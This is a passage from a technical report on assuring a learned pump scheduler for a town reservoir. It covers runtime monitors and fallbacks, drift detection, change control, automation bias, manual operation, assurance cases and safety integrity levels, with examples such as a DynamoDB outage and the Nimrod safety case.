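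Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The first Enactor then overwrote it with its old plan, because its check was out of date. The second Enactor had begun deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just gone into use. This removed every address for the database in that region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

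A reduced version with five steps shows the fault. The slow Enactor checks and then writes, while the fast one checks, writes and cleans up. These steps can interleave in ten orders, and in two of them the clean-up deletes the live plan. Ordinary tests will rarely produce either order, because an Enactor normally finishes quickly. To catch the fault, a test would have had to deliberately delay one Enactor while the other continued. Formal modelling, in which software checks every possible order, would also find it. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team named formal modelling among the lessons, according to a write-up of the team's talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

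A monitor at the point of action could have stopped the failure by repeating the age check at the moment of writing, refusing to delete a plan in use, or rejecting an empty list of addresses. For the reservoir, suppose that at 5 a.m., with the level at 3 metres, the scheduler issues a command to stop both pumps and the monitor approves it. The command becomes dangerous if the radio link delivers it at 8 a.m., when the level is 1.4 metres and demand is at its peak. The pumping station should therefore reject any command more than a minute or two old, and the monitor should check the level when the command takes effect.

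Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages Amazon's servers then collapsed under its backlog. No procedure existed for this, so engineers improvised for three hours. Later, an automatic health check kept removing working equipment from service until engineers switched off the automatic response. AWS has since planned a limit on how much capacity the health check can remove, which is the kind of rate limit engineers put on a learned controller. It also disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

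### Detecting drift

A plant can also change so slowly that nothing fails on any particular day. Suppose a new housing estate adds 10 cubic metres an hour to the town's demand and the model's forecasts do not include it. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the model previously just met its 99% requirement, its errors now exceed the 40-cubic-metre limit about 2.6 times a day instead of once, and an operator is unlikely to notice the difference.

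A running total will. Each evening, the town calculates *e*, the day's average demand minus the average forecast, and updates

*S*<sub>today</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>yesterday</sub> + *e* − 5).

Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the forecasts are right on average, subtracting 5 each day pulls the total back towards zero. With the new estate, *e* averages 10 and the total rises by about 5 a day, so an alarm set at 50 goes off after roughly ten days. If *e* normally varies by about 10 from day to day, false alarms occur about once every two and a half years. They will be more frequent in practice because a hot week produces several similar errors in a row. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falling demand.

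This check needs the true outcome, which the reservoir's meters supply within 15 minutes. When outcomes arrive late or rarely, engineers can monitor the inputs instead, for example by counting how often the temperature is outside the range in the training data. This method can raise false alarms, though, because changed inputs may not make the model worse, and it can miss a decline that happens while the inputs look normal.

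Forecast errors also don't reveal some important kinds of drift. A level sensor that reads 5 centimetres too high still measures every rise and fall correctly, so the predictions appear accurate. Operators can detect this error only by checking the reading against a second sensor or a measuring staff. Pump wear does appear in the water balance, because the level ends up lower than calculated.

Daily retraining can hide the problem. If the vendor lets the model learn how much each pump delivers, its predictions will stay accurate as the pumps wear out. But the proof that the fallback can protect the fire reserve is based on each pump delivering 200 cubic metres an hour. Once each delivers only 150, the two together just match peak demand, and the fallback can no longer raise the level. The town should therefore also compare the plant with a reference that isn't updated automatically, such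 as the original flow tests.

### Changes that reopen the evidence

When the system changes, whether after an alarm or as planned, the town has to decide which earlier evidence still applies. That depends on which assumptions the change affects. Repeating every test after each retraining would be too expensive, but without any retesting the town would be relying on results from an earlier version of the system.

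| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on newer data | Forecast tests, simulations, failure-free hours | Held-out forecasts by season, replay, simulation |
| Vendor's model update | The same, plus interfaces and timing | The same, plus bench tests and a test of returning to the old version |
| Recalibrated or replaced level sensor | Sensor accuracy; anything the model learned from the old sensor | Comparison with a measuring staff; a few days of shadow mode |
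| New pump | Pump delivery, the simulator, the fallback's proof | Flow test, new switching levels, fallback test |
| Growth in peak demand | The operating domain and the switching levels | Forecast tests and the switching calculation |
| Advisory mode to direct control | Any result that relied on a person screening commands | Limited live operation |

Retraining does not invalidate the monitor's proof, but if peak demand grows from 300 to 330 cubic metres an hour, the lower switching level must rise from 1.30 to about 1.33 metres, even though no software has changed. Recalibration can also cause a brief error. If a technician corrects a sensor by 5 centimetres, a model that works out demand from changes in level will register an extra 100 cubic metres an hour for one interval, so the technician should put the scheduler on hold first.

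Recent US audits show how reviews can miss such changes. On 13 October 2026, staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, published lessons from the year's audits against the grid's cybersecurity standards. The security firm Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises three of them. New solar, wind or battery plants were operating commercially before their owners had assessed their control systems. One company waited more than a year because it meant to register only when every phase of the project was complete. In other cases, an affiliate or contractor controlled several companies' generators from one place. Each company rated its own systems low impact, although the combined systems met the criteria for medium impact. Finally, AI tools were increasingly present in protected networks. Companies generally had them under control but managed their access in different ways.

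The AI tools in FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so this is not evidence about plant controllers. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, Keirsten Brager interprets the three lessons as failures of change control, although FERC did not present them that way. Her interpretation is persuasive because in each case the system could do more than its last review had covered. Brager lists changes that should reopen an approval, including new permissions, new data connections, a new model version and the removal of a human approval step. For a model version, the utility should keep the date, the release notes, the validation results and the decision on whether to return to the old version.

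A vendor's update is the easiest of these to miss. Under the CIP-010 standard, utilities keep a baseline of each system's configuration and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that baseline, so the utility's change process may never see it. A contract could require the vendor to give notice, and the town could also replay the same 1,000 past situations each week. If the scheduler's commands differ from the previous week's, someone has changed the system. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* reports that FERC has repeatedly complained that a written policy is not enough without evidence that staff apply it consistently.

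Small utilities could face the same problem as the shared control centres. If ten towns buy the same scheduler, each may consider it a minor system, but one bad update could affect all ten at once. The vendor should update one town first and wait for the results before updating the others.

### Automation bias

Many utilities would answer all these concerns by saying that an operator can reject a bad command or switch the scheduler off. This safeguard depends on how well people notice the mistakes of a system that is usually right. People tend to rely on such a system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows the system's bad advice. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission when they assumed the grid was healthy because their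 alarms were silent.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people missed events that a computer aid failed to report and how often they followed its wrong advice. Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, either alone or with an aid that was usually correct. Those working alone responded to 97% of the critical events, while those with the aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other gauges, which they had been told were fully reliable, contradicted it.

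*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment closer to supervisory control, in which 24 participants supervised a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about one in five followed it, but participants in general checked less information than they needed to verify its advice. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. This suggests that operators should see the scheduler make mistakes, for example in a training simulator, before they supervise it.

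Professional experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong automated advice, but does not fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. Training in AI does not fully protect people either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed such training. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

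None of these experiments took place in a utility's control room, where operators know their plant well and may have longer to think. But participants met wrong advice within a session of about an hour, whereas an operator may go weeks without seeing any. If the scheduler issues one unsafe command in 1,000 hours, then in advisory mode, with 96 recommendations a day, one recommendation in 4,000 would be bad, or one every six weeks. If five operators share the shifts, each would see one about every seven months, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

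Suppose an operator catches 59% of unsafe commands, like the students with the aid. Unsafe commands would then get through once in about 2,400 hours instead of once in 1,000. By comparison, the monitor and fallback were supposed to stop 99 in 100. The operator could catch even fewer if the control-room screen shows the same stuck sensor reading that caused the scheduler's error, because the bad command would then look sensible.

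### Running the plant by hand

An operator who does notice the problem still has to keep the water flowing. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports on a 2026 survey of industrial sites by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Only 15% of the 696 respondents said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said this was partly possible, and 40% did not know.

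The question is about losing all central control, which is worse than losing a learned scheduler while the local controllers keep working. The answers are also opinions, not test results. Still, the 40% who did not know are a bad sign, because anyone who had taken part in a two-day exercise would know. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them.

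Senior executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attack took over their business networks, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two surveys asked different questions, and Hinton notes that SANS does not give the number of executives. According to Zorz, plant managers and frontline operators had to attend only 58% of the exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. Managers may therefore agree on a plan in these exercises without showing that anyone can carry it out.

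Other surveys give higher figures because their questions don't mention 48 hours. In 2023, 56% of organisations told SANS that they had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. In a SANS survey of the water sector, 61% of respondents said they had tested and confirmed manual operation. The duration matters because one experienced person can handle an afternoon of manual operation, but two days require several shifts of experienced people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

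Water may also be easier to run by hand than other services. One person with a radio can start a pump and watch a reservoir, but nobody can adjust dozens of generators by hand every few seconds. A learned controller could make the figures worse, because operators who no longer choose the pumps each day will gradually forget how.

### When an override counts as a safeguard

A manual switch is therefore only part of the evidence. The town first has to show that the operator has enough time to use it. With both pumps off at peak demand, the water level falls from 1.30 metres to the fire reserve in 30 minutes. If the operator notices the alarm in 5 minutes, works out the problem in 10 and can start the pumps from the control room, there are 15 minutes to spare. If the radio link is down and the pumping station is a 25-minute drive away, the operator will arrive too late. Engineers should measure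 these times on a night shift with one person on duty, because desk estimates will be too short.

The operator also needs information that does not come through the scheduler. This includes at least a second reading of the level and how old it is, the state of each pump measured by its motor current, and whether the monitor is still working. Displaying the scheduler's planned levels for the next few hours would also help, because the operator could compare them with the real level. An explanation generated by the learned model is less useful as a safeguard, because a fault in the model's inputs will make the explanation wrong in the same way.

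Skilled operators can run the plant under the conditions that require them to take over from the controller. They must know to stop the pumps one at a time to avoid a pressure surge, and which streets lose water first if a pump fails. Operators also need permission to act on a suspicion. If managers question every override that raises the electricity bill, operators will wait until they are certain, and half an hour gives them little time to become certain.

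Practice is the only one of these requirements that directly produces a success rate. To claim with 95% confidence that operators will rescue the reservoir at least nine times in ten, the town needs 29 unannounced drills without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. It can run these drills safely by injecting false readings into a training copy of the control room. At one drill a month, this would take almost two and a half years, but if each of five operators did one a month, it would take six months. The drills should include stuck sensors and commands that look reasonable, and some should take place at night and at weekends. Even 29 successes in a row would only support the claim that operators fail at most one time in ten, so the town could count the operator as a useful extra layer behind the monitor and fallback, but not as a replacement for either.

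## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into an argument

By now the town has forecast tests, simulation results, a calculation of the switching levels, three months of trial data and a log of operator drills. No single item justifies letting the scheduler run the pumps, and even all of them together aren't enough until someone explains why they show that the reservoir will be safe. An assurance case provides that explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

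According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the practice of writing down the argument as well as the test results dates to the 1970s. Cases for large systems can get very long. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

### The parts of a case

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu and colleagues describe as the most used, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

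| Part | Meaning, with an example | In GSN | In CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A statement that is true or false: "the fallback takes over within 10 minutes" | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Argument | The reason why evidence or smaller claims establish a claim | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | A measurement, test or analysis: a log of timed disconnections | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
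| Context | What the claim is about: one version of the scheduler | Context | Part of a more precise claim |
| Assumption | Something accepted without support: "demand never exceeds 300 m³/h" | Assumption | A claim with nothing beneath it |

The notations differ mostly in vocabulary, which matters less than the distinction between context and assumption. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false too. If the context changes, for instance because the vendor installs a new version, the old claim may still be true, but it is about software that the town no longer uses.

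### A case for the reservoir scheduler

The top claim has to name the version, the operating domain and the authority, because "the scheduler is safe" could be true in advisory mode and false in direct control. For the fire reserve, the town might write:

*With version 4.2 of the scheduler switching both pumps without approval while the level reads between 1.30 and 3.41 metres, and with the plant inside its operating domain, the reservoir falls below 1.0 metre less than once in 100,000 hours.*

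The operating domain is the one set out with the requirements table. Five subclaims support the top claim. Each has one kind of evidence and at least one defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits: a handover at 1.30 m leaves the fallback enough water | Calculation of the worst fall in 25 minutes | New houses have pushed peak demand above 300 m³/h | This summer's meter records |
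| Monitor: with the fallback, it deals with at least 99 in 100 unsafe commands | 370 staged commands on the test bench | The level sensor was working in all 370 | More tests, with stuck and offset sensors |
| Fallback: both pumps run within 10 minutes of a handover | Weekly sessions on the real pumps | Staff plan every session, and the radio link is always up | Unannounced disconnections |
| Forecast quality: forecasts are good enough that unsafe commands occur less than once in 1,000 hours | Forecasts for periods kept out of training | The optimiser can issue an unsafe command even when the forecast is right | 3,700 hours of live running with no unsafe command |
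| Change control: this evidence still describes the system in use | Change log and weekly replay of 1,000 past situations | Replay tests the software, but a worn pump changes the plant | Regular flow tests |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names for the different kinds of defeater. Rising demand is a rebutting defeater because it gives a reason to think the claim is false. If a technician had filled in the bench results from memory, that would be an undermining defeater because it would make the evidence unreliable. The doubt about the optimiser is an undercutting defeater because the conclusion doesn't follow even if the forecasts are excellent.

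The figure of 100,000 hours still depends on the scheduler and its safeguards failing independently. The top claim also requires that nothing else the scheduler does can empty the reservoir. Stopping both pumps at once could empty it if the pressure surge burst its supply pipe.

This would not count as a failure under the case as written, because a burst main puts the plant outside the operating domain. The town should exclude from the operating domain only bursts that the scheduler did not cause. It should also have the monitor make the pumps stop one at a time, and add a sixth subclaim for that rule.

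### What "the model is accurate, so the system is safe" leaves out

Drawn as a case, this argument consists of one claim and one piece of evidence with nothing in between. To fill the gap, the vendor would have to show that:

- the model stays accurate in the conditions that its own commands create, which the village's model did not;
- accurate predictions lead to safe commands;
- the commands reach the pumps, and the pumps respond;
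- something catches the commands that are unsafe;
- the model that passed the tests is the one now running.

A forecast test on past data establishes none of these. In the reservoir case, it supports only one of the five subclaims, and that one also requires evidence from live operation.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare AI assurance with the eight steps of developing a system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system should do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, check that these address the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify what they built, and write the assurance case. Testing a model's accuracy is part of only the verification step.

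According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to failures in the check on safety requirements, and often in the steps before it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Their claim about modern aircraft is sweeping, but the reservoir's stuck level sensor is the same kind of hazard, and a better demand forecast would not remove it. They add that learned parts are difficult to verify, so another component that engineers can verify has to compensate, as the monitor does in the reservoir.

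### Assurance 2.0

Often, the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 framework, worry that such steps can hide flaws. In their framework, every step should eventually be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires a "side claim" that states the condition under which the step works. For the reservoir, the side claim is that the subclaims cover every way the scheduler could empty it. Reviewers can then challenge that statement directly instead of having to notice that something is missing.

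Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion drawn from it. "The monitor passed 370 tests" is a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nearly any system will eventually pass any number of tests if failures don't count. A monitor that misses one command in ten would collect 370 passes in about 411 attempts. Before concluding that the monitor misses fewer than one command in 100, the town needs the more precise claim that the monitor passed 370 tests in a row and failed no others.

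To weigh a piece of evidence, an assessor compares how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the town offers three months without a failure as evidence that the reservoir fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If it fails at exactly that rate, the chance of a clean three months is 98%. If it really fails 12 times a year, the chance is 5%, and the measure is 0.90. But if it fails once a year, the chance is 78%, and the measure is only 0.11. A clean trial is therefore good evidence that the scheduler isn't terrible and poor evidence that it is better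 than mediocre. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer to make this comparison informally, without numbers.

Under Assurance 2.0, people can stop examining a case when it is indefeasible, which means that they have looked hard for doubts, dealt with those they found, and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Suppose an engineer objects that none of the 370 bench tests included a faulty level sensor. If new tests show that the monitor doesn't work when the sensor is stuck, the objection stands and the town has to change the design. If the monitor does work, the objection and its answer stay on file for later reviewers. The town may also accept a doubt that it can't remove, provided the risk is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to advanced AI models, so a case fails if it has a significant doubt that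 nobody can remove.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, though they write mainly about conventional systems. This standard is demanding for a learned controller because nobody understands a large neural network that well. The reservoir's case comes closer than most because it relies chiefly on a short monitor program and a simple fallback, which people can understand.

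### Confidence as a number

Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in each of the five subclaims, all of which have to be true for the top claim to hold. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even if they aren't independent, the five 5% doubts add up to at most 25%, so confidence is at least 75%.

Bloomfield and Rushby used both calculations in 2024 and noted that, oddly, deleting part of a case increases the result. If the town dropped change control from its case, the 77% would rise to 81%. They answer that the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the top claim, so the assessors would have to reject the argument before calculating anything. They also say that the values mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing arguments, or parts of the same one.

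By August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending the two formulas for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims cover separate circumstances, a weighted average may be suitable. If they address the same concern in different ways, such as testing a program and analysing its code, confidence in the claim can be higher than confidence in the individual subclaims. Multiplication is still right for some steps, and the reservoir's top step looks like one of them, because every subclaim has to hold.

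They also combine confidence in a case with the risk if the case is wrong:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the case is wrong).

Suppose the town is 95% sure of its case for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, but the rate could be one in 1,000 hours if the case is wrong. The overall rate is then about one failure in 17,000 hours, and 84% of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Improving the claimed rate to one in a million hours would lower the overall rate only slightly, so the town would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

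Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made the best-known criticism of such numbers. They took 12 published methods for calculating confidence, altered the inventors' examples, and showed that every method could give implausible results. In one example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% averaged 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9%.

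Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic first, and that nobody would accept an argument with almost no confidence in its hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby's method would give 0.009% if someone did the calculation anyway. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That answer is fair if assessors remember to lower the ten figures. The reply also leaves the hardest part, deciding whether the argument is sound, to human judgement.

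The 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) also preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. All had worked on real cases, and their most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the findings give a utility no reason to approve a controller because a calculation gave 95% confidence.

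### Published cases

Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, built part of an assurance case for Nordic32, a reference model of a power-transmission network with 32 substations. They began with the claim that the network meets its critical reliability requirements. They narrowed this to reliability under specified cyberattacks, then replaced the real network with a simulation. They then split reliability into two measurable properties: the network loses no more than 20% of its nominal power, and each consumer has a supply at least 99% of the time. They applied the second to individual consumers because a good average could hide some who had no power.

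Using a simulation in place of the real network required the side claim that the two behave alike. When the researchers tried to support this claim, they found that their model kept each consumer's demand constant, whereas real demand fluctuates. A team that looked only at the simulation's results could easily have missed this difference.

The case is far from complete. It covers only one type of attack, through a substation's firewall, and leaves the detailed results to other papers. The 99% target is also lenient, since it lets a consumer go without power for nearly 88 hours a year. The network's control software was automatic but not learned, so the case demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about learned controllers.

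Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) come closer to the reservoir's design in a 135-page set of templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One template covers a monitor around a learned component, with separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. Another covers changes to the system over time. The templates are outlines that a developer must fill in, and they often omit the side claims to save space.

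Most learned systems with published cases are in other fields, as with the AMLAS examples. Yu and colleagues collected five cases for their experiments, including one for the software that predicts other vehicles' movements in Baidu's self-driving system and one for a medical infusion pump. Each has between 24 and 76 elements, far fewer than the air traffic control case, and some have gaps. The infusion pump's case includes a claim that the designers have dealt with the risk of overdose, but no support for it. A utility can borrow the structure of such cases, but it will have to supply nearly all the content.

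### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, found that the case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". This happened because the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying and treated writing the case as a box-ticking exercise, according to passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety". The faults he listed include excessive length, obscure language,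 routine outsourcing and too little input from operators.

The town could make the same mistake. After the scheduler has run for two years without incident, the town might pay a consultant to write an assurance case that everyone expects to pass, and the consultant might never speak to the people who know why the pumps must stop one at a time.

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her criticisms is confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

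Defenders of safety cases can point to the Nimrod Review itself, which concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave proposed reforming safety cases and renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that engineers always write them at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection.

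Bloomfield and Rushby offer the most practical answer. They suggest searching for defeaters throughout, and add that a separate team could write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

These remedies depend heavily on who applies them. A vendor's engineers will tend to think of defeaters they can answer, and the Nimrod case failed even though it had an independent adviser. For the reservoir, the operators should probably write the countercase, because they know the plant and would have to deal with an empty reservoir.

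### Whether cases make systems safer

Leveson (2011) went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. Comparing industries gives weak evidence in either direction, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case, and regulators are more likely to require safety cases where the danger is already high.

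Supporters don't have strong evidence of a benefit either. Habli and colleagues reply that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost. That makes it unfair to single out safety cases, but it doesn't give a utility a reason to pay for one. Some of the better evidence is anecdotal. For example, Netkachova and colleagues found an unrealistic demand model while writing their safety case.

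Researchers could test whether writing an assurance case helps teams find faults. They could give 20 teams the same pump-control design with ten hidden faults, have half of them write a case while the others spend the same time on ordinary reviews and tests, and count the faults each team finds. Until there is good evidence of this kind, the town should value its case for the particular gaps it exposes and should not treat having a case as evidence of safety.

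### Keeping the case up to date

The Nimrod's safety case also did not account for the effects of ageing, according to Haddon-Cave. A learned scheduler changes much faster than an airframe, so its case can be out of date within weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, warns that a well-supported claim can lapse when the hardware, software, calibration or task changes. Diemert and colleagues describe growing interest in "dynamic" assurance cases, which people revise as the system changes.

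For the reservoir, the town could connect each subclaim to a check it already runs. An alarm from the running total of forecast errors would reopen the forecast claim, an unexpected difference in the weekly replay would reopen the change-control claim, and missed fallback tests would reopen the fallback claim. Whenever a claim reopens, the scheduler should return to advisory mode or hand control to the fallback until someone resolves the doubt.

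Some doubts depend on facts that no sensor records. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater, including its possible impact, the reason for raising or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. Suppose an engineer dismisses the doubt about rising demand because nobody plans to build houses nearby. With that reason on file, a planning application two years later should reopen the question, even though the people handling it would otherwise have no reason to think of the pumps.

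Updating also lets a utility start with a smaller claim. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a new type of aircraft can enter service with assurance for only the first few months and the first few aircraft, and experience then supports the next stage. If assessors begin 95% confident that there are no critical faults, a period without failure makes it likely that a period about ten times as long will also be free of critical failures. Three months without failure would then support roughly two and a half more years, but only for the same version in similar conditions, and only if the initial 95% was justified.

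The benefits of continuous updating are largely unmeasured. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes levels of trustworthiness, the highest of which requires a system to remain trustworthy through controlled change, but it presents this level as a target for developers rather than documenting systems that have reached it.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of pages after every change is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored whether such models could find defeaters in two case studies. Yu and colleagues later used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to review four published cases for clarity, correct notation, completeness and strength of argument. They used three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

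The models' average scores looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors), but their individual ratings did not agree. A statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and was negative in nine of the 12 comparisons. A developer who didn't like one model's rating could probably get a more favorable one from another model.

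The written comments were more useful. One of the researchers rated how informative they were, from 1 (best) to 5. Average ratings ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with simple instructions and from 1.1 to 2.05 when the instructions set out the review step by step. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that nothing supported the claim about excessive doses in the infusion pump case, and suggested adding test results. All four models' comments also sometimes contained fabrications, such as references to parts of a case that did not exist. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed.

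All four models were released by May 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. The study also had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so it can't show how many the models missed, which is what a utility most needs to know. The town could test this by deleting a piece of evidence from a copy of its own case, or replacing a side claim with a false one, and checking whether the model detects the change. As with the operators' drills, 29 successes in a row would support a claim that the model detects at least nine in ten flaws of that kind. Hazards that nobody wrote into the case, such as the pressure surge, would need a separate test.

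## What regulators and certifiers accept

So far, only the town has needed to accept its assurance case. An insurer or regulator may also want to see it, and a vendor will often answer their questions with a certificate. How strong that certificate is as evidence depends on what someone actually examined.

### Certificates, approvals and guidance

A product certificate covers one type of device or one version of a program. A certification body checks the design, development records and tests against a published standard, then lists the conditions of use. Its engineers usually have not seen the plant. A certified float switch can still fail to prevent an overflow if an electrician mounts it above the rim of the reservoir.

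Approval of an installation applies to a single plant. A regulator, or the owner's safety engineers where no regulator has this role, judges whether the switch is acceptable for that plant's reservoir, pumps and staff. A utility that follows voluntary guidance gets neither a certificate nor an approval, but the guidance can become binding if a contract or a regulator refers to it.

Vendors may also show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The certificate covers the vendor's procedures, and a vendor with good procedures can still sell a faulty model.

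### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software. Engineers work out how much risk a function has to remove, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one failure band for functions that the plant needs at most once a year and another for functions that it needs more often or continuously. The last column applies the 3/*r* rule to the highest failure rate in each hourly band.

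| Level | Chance of failure each time the plant needs the function | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
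| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 34,000 years |

The hourly band applies to the reservoir's monitor and fallback because the scheduler may issue an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, or almost nine times a year. The town's target of less than one failure in 100,000 hours only just qualifies as SIL 1, the lowest of the four grades. The first column is easy to use by mistake, and it would put the system on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, since the monitor and fallback should deal with at least 99 unsafe commands in 100. The bench tests, drills and five months of live running described in earlier sections all go to support a SIL 1 rating.

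A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the pump or valve. In a catalogue, "SIL 2" beside a controller usually means that engineers may use it in a SIL 2 function if they follow the conditions in its manual. If a relay between the controller and the pump is corroded, the function doesn't achieve SIL 2, even though the controller is certified.

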